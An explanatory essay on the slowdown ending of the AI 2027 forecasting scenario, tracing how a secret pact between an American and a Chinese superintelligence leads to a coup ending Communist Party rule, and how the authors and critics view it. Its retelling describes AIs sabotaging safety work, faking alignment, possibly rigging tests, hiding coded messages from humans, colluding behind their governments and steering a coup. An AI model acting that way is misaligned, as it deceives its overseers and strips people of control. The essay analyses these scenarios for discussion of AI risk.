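# The fall of Chinese Communist Party rule in AI 2027's slowdown ending

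## What is AI 2027, and how does its slowdown ending lead to a contest between two superintelligences?

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it online in April 2025. Its readers outside the field include Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, AI with goals that nobody intended kills almost all of humanity. In the slowdown ending, humans stay in control, the United States comes to dominate the world, and around 2030 the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) falls in a bloodless coup that American and Chinese AIs planned.

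That coup comes at the end of a rivalry between the United States and China, and humans drive most of that rivalry. It begins with a theft in February 2027. A year later, the American president decides to win it outright, some months before the two sides' AIs make a deal with each other.

### Authors and method

Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a shorter forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and generally held up well. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, worked out the figures on chips and security. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he takes no credit for the forecast itself.

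The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The group wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. It also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which a dozen or so players act out the arrival of advanced AI in an afternoon. These games start in April 2027 of the story. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that this is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The games diverge after that point. China invades Taiwan in some of them, and a few end in a world war. Everything in the story that bears on the fall of the CCP happens after April 2027.

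In AXRP's *50*, an August 2026 episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions (timing, misalignment, government involvement), then filled in many details they knew to be individually improbable. The pact between two AIs and the coup in China are presumably among those details. A note on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website has said since November 2025 that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead estimate that real progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. They also acknowledge that the story was wrong about China, where the state does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the story.

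Lifland and his co-authors wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. They then returned to the same fork and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, rather than what ought to happen. Lifland recalls that they tried for some time to write a more robust version, with a pause long enough to make the AI reliably safe, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made such a pause believable. The slowdown ending therefore keeps the race with China.

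### Superintelligence, alignment and compute

AI 2027 defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It predicts that superintelligence will come from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. It measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 20 means that a company using its AIs makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in 20 weeks without them. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips.

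An AI is aligned if it has the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it does not. Developers cannot enter these goals directly, so they write a document setting out the intended goals and rules (the "Spec" in the story), train a neural network on it, and observe how the network behaves. An AI that has only learned to appear to have adopted the Spec may pass the same tests as one that has adopted it. This definition of alignment also does not specify whose wishes the AI serves. According to a short summary by the AI Futures Project, the superintelligence in the slowdown ending is aligned to senior company and government officials.

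Computing power, or "compute", means the specialised chips on which companies train and run their AIs. The plot depends on the claim that compute decides who wins the race, which AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends. Once AIs do the research, clever researchers are no longer scarce, but every new idea still needs chips to test it. In the group's model, making the research workforce a thousand times larger and every member as good as the best human in the field speeds up progress only 25-fold. If that is right, a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent hardly matters.

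The group put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. But the number of chips a single project can use matters more. American companies split their share among themselves, so China can stay close by pooling most of its own. The group acknowledges that this argument depends on when AI takes off. If that happens only in the 2030s, when China may be making good chips in quantity, China will be in a strong position.

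### From the theft to the vote

In the story, China's leader commits the state to AI in mid-2026. The best Chinese researchers gather around one fictional company, DeepCent, and most new chips go to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. DeepCent remains about six months behind OpenBrain, the leading American company, which is also fictional. So in February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and whoever has them can run the model. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little harm to the Tianwan site because China has cut it off from outside networks. Both countries also move military forces around Taiwan.

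The theft keeps China in the race but still behind. By August 2027, AI makes research 10 times faster at DeepCent and 25 times faster at OpenBrain, and DeepCent is two months behind. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%, while all American companies together hold 70%. Because it is behind, China approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. Meanwhile, the US government prepares a plan to give OpenBrain the other American companies' data centres, and asks the Pentagon how it could bomb the Chinese ones.

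In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. The company's own researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, apparently so that its successor will serve Agent-4 and not the Spec. Their memo reaches the *New York Times* in October. Amid the outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind.

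The story splits here into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, two of those six members vote the other way, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives.

### What the slowdown costs

OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in outside experts, catches the isolated copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain spends a month building this weaker model, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

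The United States responds by pooling its chips. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this because they get a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The remaining American chips are either too scattered to include or in use for critical work.

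The merger also changes the Oversight Committee, which now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AIs, so that nobody gets superhuman help in plotting against the rest. This precaution is sensible because a few members have imagined taking over the world, but it does much less to protect people outside the committee, in America or in China.

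### Why diplomacy fails and China gambles

The merger alarms China. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so human ingenuity can no longer make up for China's shortage of chips, and its fivefold disadvantage in compute should turn into a growing gap in capability. Beijing wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it cannot get a slowdown.

In December 2027, the diplomats have five options: do nothing, go to war, pause all AI development, merge the two national efforts into one international project, or create an international regulator like the one for nuclear energy. Engineers in both countries think they could police an agreement, for example by having inspectors check that chips are switched off or by using tamper-resistant devices to report what the chips are doing. But the diplomats do nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls. AI 2027 attributes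 the failure to reach an agreement to politics. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts its engineers' assurances enough to stake its security on them.

AI 2027 covers this large turning point briefly, and the stated reasons are probably not the only ones. A country with five times its rival's compute has an obvious motive to keep racing. That motive is explicit in the race ending, where China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause and OpenBrain's leadership asks the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

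DeepCent has heard about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same defect. OpenBrain could lose a few months because the President could shut down its American rivals' projects and give it most of their chips. China has already pooled nearly all its resources, so it can't make up lost time this way and needs an alignment method that works fast and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one, and the science is too immature to show which of them are wrong. In January 2028 the CCP orders DeepCent to adopt such a method, a decision AI 2027 attributes to "wishful thinking". DeepCent's staff know less about the problem than OpenBrain's did the previous August, and they choose a method that looks sound to everyone present. The method fails, and DeepCent's next model, DeepCent-2, will be misaligned and will hide it.

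The Americans make much the same mistake in the race ending, under much the same pressure, when the Oversight Committee accepts quick fixes as a cure. The scenario therefore doesn't simply contrast American care with Chinese recklessness. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is partly lucky. By April 2028, AIs have written most of the evidence that its newest model is safe, and some researchers beg for more time, but the company presses on because DeepCent is close behind. Lifland says the Americans in this ending could not be very confident that things would go well.

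### "We win, they lose"

By February 2028 the compute advantage has begun to tell. OpenBrain's Safer-3 multiplies research speed by 200 and DeepCent-1 by 150, while American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%. Safer-3 also gives superhumanly good advice, and the President and OpenBrain's chief executive ask it to help chart a path forward. It sets out three strategies:

- **Do nothing.** America keeps its AIs bottled up, China does not, and China ends up with an overwhelming advantage.
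- **Race hard.** America builds up its AI until it can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". Safer-3 warns that China may see this coming and go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons.
- **Make a deal.** Each side gets most of what it wants, the risk of war falls, and both have more time to handle the technology safely.

The President consults his advisers and the Oversight Committee and chooses to race. AI 2027 calls this the "We win, they lose" strategy and, in a footnote, traces the phrase to the investor Marc Andreessen. The reasoning it gives for the President is that China might not fight, and that if it did, there would probably still be time for a deal before anyone used nuclear weapons.

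DeepCent-1 is making similar arguments in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones where AIs can build a robot economy without the usual red tape, and OpenBrain starts converting car factories. In April, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a full superintelligence. In May, the President tells the public that superhuman AI exists, while the factories produce new robots and the Pentagon gets first pick. By June, DeepCent-2, which is also superhuman, is advising the Chinese government.

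Safer-3 drew up the options from which the President chose, so its influence on him is hard to rule out. But AI 2027 does not show it recommending the race. Safer-3 saw some remaining danger of losing control of its successors and thought that more room for caution would reduce it. A deal offered that room, and the President turned it down. Nothing in the text shows him ordering a coup or thinking of one, but the strategy he picked already allowed for bringing China down from within. China's leader could see that danger without a superintelligence's help, since in the race ending he understands by November 2027 that advanced AI could let America easily change his country's regime. Humans had made victory over China the American goal five months before Safer-4 bargained in secret with DeepCent-2 in July 2028.

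## How do the two AIs strike their deal, and how does Communist Party rule end?

The secret bargain comes a month after the United States has tried, and failed, to warn China about DeepCent-2.

### The failed warning

In June 2028 the two countries hold another summit. Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. The humans keep up the formalities while the AIs steer the talks on both sides. DeepCent and the CCP did not fully trust their AIs at first, but those AIs are now superhuman at everything, including persuasion. They work inside the military, advise the government and have produced a lot of convincing evidence that they are trustworthy.

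Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell Chinese leaders this and offer to prove it if given access to DeepCent-2's weights. The leaders suspect a ruse and refuse. Handing over the weights would give America the model itself, as China knows from stealing Agent-2.

The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China could run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run them, presumably so that DeepCent-2 does not test itself. According to the tests, DeepCent-2 is aligned. The talks make no further progress after the American diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has effectively run security at those data centres.

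The AI Futures Project never confirms the sabotage. The result was wrong, but the older models might simply have built the tests badly. Beijing has no good way to find out, because it would have to trust America to rely on an American inspection, and its own inspection would run on machines that DeepCent-2 guards. The American warning is weak evidence, because an America set on winning the race would have had reason to give the same warning about a loyal Chinese AI.

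### The bargain

In July, while the governments are still negotiating, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without China's knowledge. It admits that it is completely misaligned, in a form it could easily deny if the Americans told Beijing. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project suggests that DeepCent-2 might plant euphemisms and coded phrases in text it writes for the public. Safer-4 would understand them, but humans would have to rely on Safer-4's explanation of what they meant, and the CCP does not trust Safer-4.

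DeepCent-2 wants power, compute and certain kinds of information, like those that helped it solve tasks in training. Ideally, it would work on interesting research problems forever and gradually colonise other stars for their resources. It does not care about China and sees the Chinese population as an obstacle. It asks what Safer-4 would offer in return for its cooperation. Safer-4 replies that, unlike DeepCent-2, it turned out aligned. It considers the Americans it serves too unambitious for now, but expects to help them one day settle the universe with utopian colonies for themselves and their allies.

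The two AIs divide the property rights to resources in space roughly by power. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of them and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The AIs set the exact shares by something more like a game-theoretic calculation than haggling. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and the humans on it, so Safer-4 can do more or less what it likes there. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow China and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for "an extra few percent of resources".

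The scenario gives no figures, but some invented ones show why both AIs gain from a deal. Suppose both expect that Safer-4 would win an open fight with 80% probability, and that the fight would destroy a tenth of everything worth having. By fighting, Safer-4 could expect 72% of space (80% of the remaining 90%) and DeepCent-2 could expect 18%. Any peaceful split that gives Safer-4 between 72% and 82% would therefore leave both better off than fighting. Say they settle on 80% for Safer-4 and 20% for DeepCent-2.

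The two AIs can also bargain over China. Suppose DeepCent-2 hardly values the survival of the Chinese government and would abandon it for anything above 0.5% of space, while Safer-4 values a China friendly to America much more and would give up as much as 10% of space for it. Any transfer between 0.5% and 10% then leaves both better off. If Safer-4 transfers 3%, its share falls from 80% to 77% but it gains something it values at 10%, while DeepCent-2's share rises from 20% to 23% and it loses something it values at only 0.5%.

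The deal works because the two AIs value what they exchange differently. DeepCent-2 can deliver China, which does not belong to it, only because the Chinese government has built it into the armed forces and relies on its advice. Nobody in the negotiation represents that government or the Chinese people.

An AI's share need not match its power so closely. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario with more competing AIs, reuses the bargain. In it, two misaligned AIs, one of them Chinese, have built up conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them. The aligned American AI, Elara-3, would probably win a war, but it hates the destruction a war would bring and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The misaligned AIs get 75% of space, while Elara-3 gets 25% and is free to act as it chooses on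 Earth. DeepCent-2 makes no such threat in the original story, which may help explain why Safer-4 gets much better terms.

### The decoy treaty and Consensus-1

Neither AI trusts the other. A promise alone would offer little assurance, since Safer-4 is getting stronger and could later take DeepCent-2's share as well, so they need a way to enforce the deal on both sides. They also need the cooperation of the two governments, which control the chips.

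The decoy treaty is a public peace agreement that gives America and China practically everything they want, and the system that enforces it will also enforce the two AIs' secret agreement. The AIs will jointly design hardware that can run only one AI, Consensus-1, which they will also design. Its first priority will be to uphold their treaty, even if it is later given other orders or someone tries to retrain it. Both countries will then replace their old chips and AIs with the new ones, and ordinary international monitoring will confirm that each is doing so.

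The deal depends on solving the alignment problem. The AI Futures Project reasons that people who can align a superintelligence to a Spec can also align one to a treaty. But in its follow-up scenario, the AIs are only fairly sure they have built their deal into Consensus-1's goals.

In August, chip factories start converting to a new design that shows any tampering. Replacing all the old chips will take several months. The two countries upgrade at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage by pulling out. They can replace their most important chips first, which discourages cheating early on. By October, a significant minority of the chips are new.

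The AIs do not have to find every chip. According to the AI Futures Project, a country that broke the treaty when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight both the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI and all of its rival's infrastructure. Hidden data centres would not help for long, because once most of a country's machines run the new AI, the treaty requires those machines to find and expose the hidden ones.

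The protection is weaker when one side is much bigger than the other. As a rough illustration, suppose strength is measured by share of the world's compute at the end of 2027, when OpenBrain has 50% and DeepCent has 10%. China could never gain by breaking the treaty. But at the 30% mark, America would still have 35 points of old chips, against 15 points of new chips on its own soil and China's 10. America's old chips would outweigh the other two groups combined until it had replaced 40% of its chips. Compute is a crude stand-in for armed force, but the calculation shows why the AIs want a supermajority of chips in both countries. Past that point, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a hard civil war at home.

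China's leaders expect the treaty to protect them from an American attack, but it hands their infrastructure to an AI that will put the treaty's terms above their orders. They have not seen all of those terms. If the secret ones include their overthrow, they would have to win that same civil war against their own machines to stay in power. The AI Futures Project does not spell this out, but it follows from the design.

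In the July chapter, the new hardware can run only Consensus-1, but in the August chapter it can run any "treaty-compliant" AI. The August version fits the rest of the story better, because Safer-4's successors are still at work in America in 2029 and 2030.

The race ending of AI 2027 has a similar treaty in 2029, under which both countries replace their AIs with an AI called Consensus-1 that supposedly wants America and China to flourish. But the two AIs that design it are both misaligned and have really agreed to work together against all humans. Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030.

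### Who knows what

DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only the decoy story, that the two AIs have worked out a peace treaty acceptable to both sides. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House. If the report was complete, the White House knows by July 2028 that China's AI is misaligned, that the public treaty hides another one, and that the Chinese government can be overthrown in return for modest concessions. The White House signs anyway, so American officials knowingly join the AIs in deceiving Beijing.

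It is less clear how many people in Washington know about the secret bargain. The Oversight Committee's members can read the logs of all conversations with the AIs, so they could presumably learn of it, but no scene shows them discussing it. Congress plays no part in the account of the treaty. That fits Kokotajlo's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that, in the story, mostly the White House is informed, while Congress and the courts are not. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, only the highest levels of the American government know of the secret terms.

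The White House would have struggled to convince Beijing of the truth, since its warning in June had already failed. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project considers whether American leaders could prove their story to China using excellent lie detectors, which superhuman AIs might be able to build by then. This would not work, because China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might rig their own to show that honest Americans were lying. Nothing in the story suggests that the White House wanted to try, and after July it had a strong interest in keeping the truth from China.

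Both governments accept the treaty, although in December 2027 neither had believed that technology could stop the other from cheating. Now their AIs make a persuasive case for verification, the speed of change frightens people, and the public wants a deal. People in both countries celebrate the treaty. The American Vice President, who was trailing badly in the presidential race in March, leads by five points in September, helped by what looks like a deal for lasting peace, and wins easily in November. AI 2027 does not state whether he knows about the deal between the AIs.

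### The fall of the Party

China then almost disappears from the story. The chapter on 2029 covers robots, fusion power, cures for many diseases and a basic income for people without work, but does not mention China's government.

AI 2027 describes the end of Communist rule in four sentences. "Sometime around 2030", surprisingly widespread pro-democracy protests break out in China. The CCP tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. The Party concludes that DeepCent-2 must have betrayed it. The protests grow into a "magnificently orchestrated, bloodless, and drone-assisted coup", followed by democratic elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning these events for years.

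AI 2027 doesn't explain what the drones do, or how a coup in a country of more than a billion people could be bloodless. The likely reasoning appears in a passage on how someone might seize power in America, where the AI Futures Project argues that once armies of AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than human armies, power depends on whom the AIs obey, and the loyalties of human soldiers matter much less. China's government has let AIs into its military and left them to guard its data centres. If they stop obeying, it may have little force left to put down protests or defend government buildings.

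Events similar to those in China take place in other countries, and geopolitical conflicts either fade or end in America's favour. Countries join a world government that leaves many decisions to its members. It is called the United Nations, but the United States obviously controls it. Rockets then start launching and people begin to settle the solar system, at which point the two AIs' shares of space would start to matter.

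### What the story leaves open

AI 2027 does not fully explain who brought down the CCP. No human in the story orders or forbids the coup. The White House heard the offer, but no scene shows anyone accepting or declining it. Safer-4 is aligned to senior officials and company leaders, so it seems unlikely to have spent years on a plan they had ruled out. However, it may have acted on what it expected them to want later, since it already thought they were not ambitious enough.

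The other evidence is thin. In an appendix on whether the Oversight Committee might seize power at home, the AI Futures Project notes that Safer-∞ could supply it with non-violent strategies, just as it "could orchestrate a bloodless coup in China". This treats the coup as something the AI can do for the people who direct it, but does not show that they ordered it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that AI companies plan to build superintelligence first and then "beat China", and that the scenario depicts what this might look like. He was describing a human aim rather than an order. The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario is slightly more direct, listing the overthrow of the CCP and other authoritarian governments among the ways Elara-3 serves America's goals.

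In its official summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says that the United States makes a deal that gives China's AI some resources in the depths of space in return for its cooperation. The summary does not mention the fall of the Party.

AI 2027 also leaves unclear whether the protests were spontaneous. The superintelligences had been planning "this" for years, which could mean the coup alone or the protests as well. On the first reading, the AIs waited for a real movement and then made sure that the Party could not crush it. On the second, they may have started the movement themselves, as AIs this good at persuasion presumably could. The protests are "surprisingly widespread", which fits either reading. It is also uncertain which AI sabotages the repression. The Party blames DeepCent-2, but China agreed in 2028 to replace its chips, so by 2030 the system at work may well be Consensus-1.

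The standing of the new Chinese government is just as uncertain. The 2028 bargain mentioned a US puppet state only as something Safer-4 might want, and nothing later confirms that Safer-4 gave up the extra few percent to get one. An election follows the coup, but the scenario doesn't mention any parties, candidates or result, or say whether the AIs that removed the old government stayed out of the choice of the new one. By contrast, it explains at some length how the Oversight Committee kept the 2028 American election mostly fair by giving both candidates much the same help from AI. Even if the Chinese vote was free, the new government might not have much independence in a world government that the United States controls.

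## Do the authors recommend this outcome, and how have readers taken it?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend the slowdown ending, and say so in three places. They do recommend one decision in it, the Oversight Committee's vote to slow down. They do not mention the overthrow of the Chinese government in any of the three disclaimers, and their later statements do not make clear whether they would welcome it.

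### What the disclaimers cover

In its introduction to the scenario, the AI Futures Project writes that AI 2027 "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is "predictive accuracy". In footnote 4, the group observes that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation because they hope the prediction will fulfil itself. It "emphatically" denies doing this and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" A commenter who signs as S.K. quotes the footnote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* (2025), a debate on the online forum LessWrong.

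A box at the fork in the story is headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". In it, the authors say they do "not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", though they do endorse some, such as slowing down rather than racing. They promise to publish policy recommendations in later work and warn that these will be "quite different from what is depicted here".

In the last disclaimer, which follows the coup and the settlement of the solar system, the authors repeat that they do not endorse many of the actions in either ending. They add that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. They regard it as their best guess at how humanity might "successfully muddle through" with the help of luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles", but not as "a plan we actually think we should aim for".

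These statements are more about the route to 2030 than the world it leads to. The group objects to "choices" and "actions" without listing them, and the only specific weakness it admits is technical. The actions it does not endorse may include the secret bargain, the deception of Beijing and the coup, but readers can't tell. The coup is especially hard to classify because AI 2027 does not show any human choosing it.

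The AI Futures Project is much warmer about the outcome. It introduces the slowdown ending as "a more hopeful way things could end". In a footnote to the chapter on 2029, it expects the long run to be "overall very positive" for most people, compared with what they expected in 2025. This doesn't contradict the disclaimers, because the group can like the outcome without being willing to risk humanity to reach it. But readers who see this as the good ending have not simply misread it.

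In the closing disclaimer, the group also says that many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and challenges them to publish ten-page scenarios of their own. A footnote qualifies this by saying that most of them are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, and expect it to go well because they think their AIs will not be misaligned in the first place. The group bases this on private conversations with people at the leading companies, most of whom do not seem to think they will need to slow down at all. The comparison is therefore about speed and alignment, and is not evidence that either company wants to bring down the Chinese government.

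### What they have said since

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander gave two aims, to offer a concrete story at all and to be right. He conceded that making such a forecast usually means being "totally humiliated". He also recalled that an early draft had made him see "why we're so worried about the arms race with China". He was expressing worry about the race itself rather than a Chinese victory, though a reader could easily confuse the two.

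By the time of the LessWrong debate later that year, Kokotajlo had gone further in disowning the story's politics. S.K. quotes him as writing that AI 2027 depicts "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists", and that his team was working on a new branch in which the government acts competently. If that description covers the slowdown ending too, it applies to the White House that hears about the secret bargain and signs the decoy treaty anyway. Kokotajlo evidently doesn't see that White House as a model, but the quoted remarks criticize only its competence and don't address whether a competent American government would also have let the coup go ahead.

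In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said he and his colleagues wrote two endings to see what success would require and which decisions separated it from disaster. They also feared that a single, fatal ending would make them look more certain than they were, and they wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers. Lifland agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should.

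This is where Lifland described the failed attempts to write a more robust ending, with more time for alignment. They suggest that the group did not pass over a safer story it found equally believable. But the difficulty he described was finding time to solve alignment, and in explaining the choice of endings he did not mention trying a version in which the Chinese government survives. His summary of the slowdown ending covers the deal between America and China, with aligned AIs on one side and misaligned ones on the other, but not the coup that follows.

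None of these remarks is directly about the Chinese coup. Alexander comes closest in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he mentions "bloodless regime change" as something a country might do with superintelligence. He is explaining the temptation to use a decisive advantage and does not recommend using it.

### Plan A

The promised recommendations appeared in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan for 80,000 Hours, alongside Luisa Rodriguez's late-July interview with Kokotajlo. They describe the two endings of AI 2027 as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power", which makes the slowdown ending sound like a second catastrophe. The 2025 text is less gloomy because it leaves open whether the Oversight Committee gives up its power.

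Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can verify that the other is complying. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

- The countries buy time by keeping AI research at a more ordinary pace, with progress every year.
- AI companies make their research completely transparent, including the values they train into their models. Customers' conversations stay private.
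- AI spreads widely, and other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- The countries can undo the arrangement. If the deal collapsed after some years, the world might have 10 or even 100 times more computing power than before, and a new race would be even faster. The plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres that went up after the deal.

Kokotajlo thinks verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments can declare to one another. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development once AIs outperform top human experts, and they can extend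 the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Life still changes very fast, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

The Chinese government is a partner in Plan A. The plan has no single global regulator, so each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does. That requires a government in Beijing that can control its AI industry and keep an agreement for a decade or so. Kokotajlo compares the relationship to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials from each country in constant contact, "planning the war together", without complete trust. He points out that the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time.

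In the slowdown ending, Beijing signs a treaty without knowing its real terms and installs machines that may later help to overthrow it. Under Plan A, China can inspect American research as America inspects Chinese research, and it has a chance to catch up, whereas the President in AI 2027 sets out to make sure it loses. A Chinese government that wanted to leave Plan A would also be in a much better position, because if the deal broke down, both countries would return roughly to where they had started. In the slowdown ending, a government that turned against the treaty would face a civil war with its own infrastructure.

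But Plan A does not promise the Communist Party a permanent future. Rodriguez and Cox give no figure for China's share of power and do not describe its government in 2040. Kokotajlo expects AI to destroy and rebuild political factions by 2037 and thinks many ideologies may wither away. He does not apply this to China, but he gives no reason communism would be exempt. His wartime comparison is also limited, since the alliance with the Soviet Union gave way to the Cold War within a few years of victory. The alliance shows that rivals can work together against a shared danger, which is all Plan A needs, but it is little guide to what they will do once the danger has passed.

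One of Kokotajlo's arguments for Plan A bears on the coup, although he doesn't make the connection. He wants Americans to see that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be of great use in struggles for power at home. It would be "extremely effective at everything", and the United States might stop being a democracy. The coup in China is an example of this ability being used against a foreign government. Plan A would guard against such seizures of power in both countries by making AI research transparent and spreading the technology among many owners.

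Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend Plan A, though they put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he calls "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he considers every alternative worse. The low odds are consistent with the failure to find a believable long pause for AI 2027. Plan A needs governments to overcome the distrust that defeats the story's diplomats in December 2027.

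### Whether a hopeful ending works as advocacy

The disclaimers have not satisfied the critic SE Gyges, who argues in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that the scenario's effect matters more than the authors' intentions, because readers broadly treat it as a recommendation. Gyges thinks readers also tend to take it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Gyges suggests that the rewriting for entertainment may be to blame, since it filled the text with techno-thriller elements, and the arms race drew attention away from the argument about safety.

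Gyges's best evidence is the plot, in which "Chinese AI is always unaligned and only American AI might be aligned", so making AI safe and making America win become the same goal. S.K. replies that humanity's survival in the story depends on whether the United States slows down, since China fails to slow down in both endings and gets a misaligned AI both times. S.K. thinks that if China were careful and America reckless, the American AI would either destroy the world or "just sell Earth to the CCP".

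S.K. is right that nothing in the mechanism of the bargain requires the aligned AI to be American. But AI 2027 does not contain the reversed version. Humans survive in only one of its two endings, the one where the United States dominates the world and the CCP falls, so readers who want humanity to live have no other ending to hope for. The authors can sincerely deny recommending the whole package and still have led readers to associate human survival with American dominance and the fall of the CCP.

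The authors did want to move people. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and Alexander told Patel that he and his colleagues had tried to make the arrival of superintelligence "feel earned", as a novelist would. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project ranks being correct first, explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience second, and specific powerful groups "maybe third". Wanting to move people is compatible with honest forecasting, but it also makes it fair to judge the scenario by its effect on readers.

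The best-known of those readers is Vice President Vance. Ross Douthat asked him on a podcast whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Gyges considers this proof that the scenario failed completely. Another commenter finds that uncharitable, arguing that Washington has thought in terms of beating China for over a decade, so it is a considerable success that a vice president doesn't dismiss a pause outright. Gyges replies that if policymakers have to choose between a pause and beating China, "the pause loses 100 times out of 100". S.K., who otherwise defends the scenario, calls Vance's reading of it "a semi-success which could be actually worse than a failure".

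Vance's answer is weak evidence for either side. He and Douthat had already been talking about an arms race, and he could have heard the worry almost anywhere in Washington. His answer also doesn't match the plot, since America wins in the slowdown ending even though it slows down and China does not. But the slowdown does make OpenBrain lose its lead for a while, so a reader who already feared a pause could find support for that fear in the story.

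Kokotajlo has since answered Vance's question more directly. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America would slow China as well. If so, America would lose less of its lead in a pause than Vance fears. AI 2027 gives some reason for doubt, since DeepCent catches up during OpenBrain's slowdown. But by then DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2 and AIs that speed up its own research, so Kokotajlo's argument looks stronger for a slowdown that begins before a theft like that.

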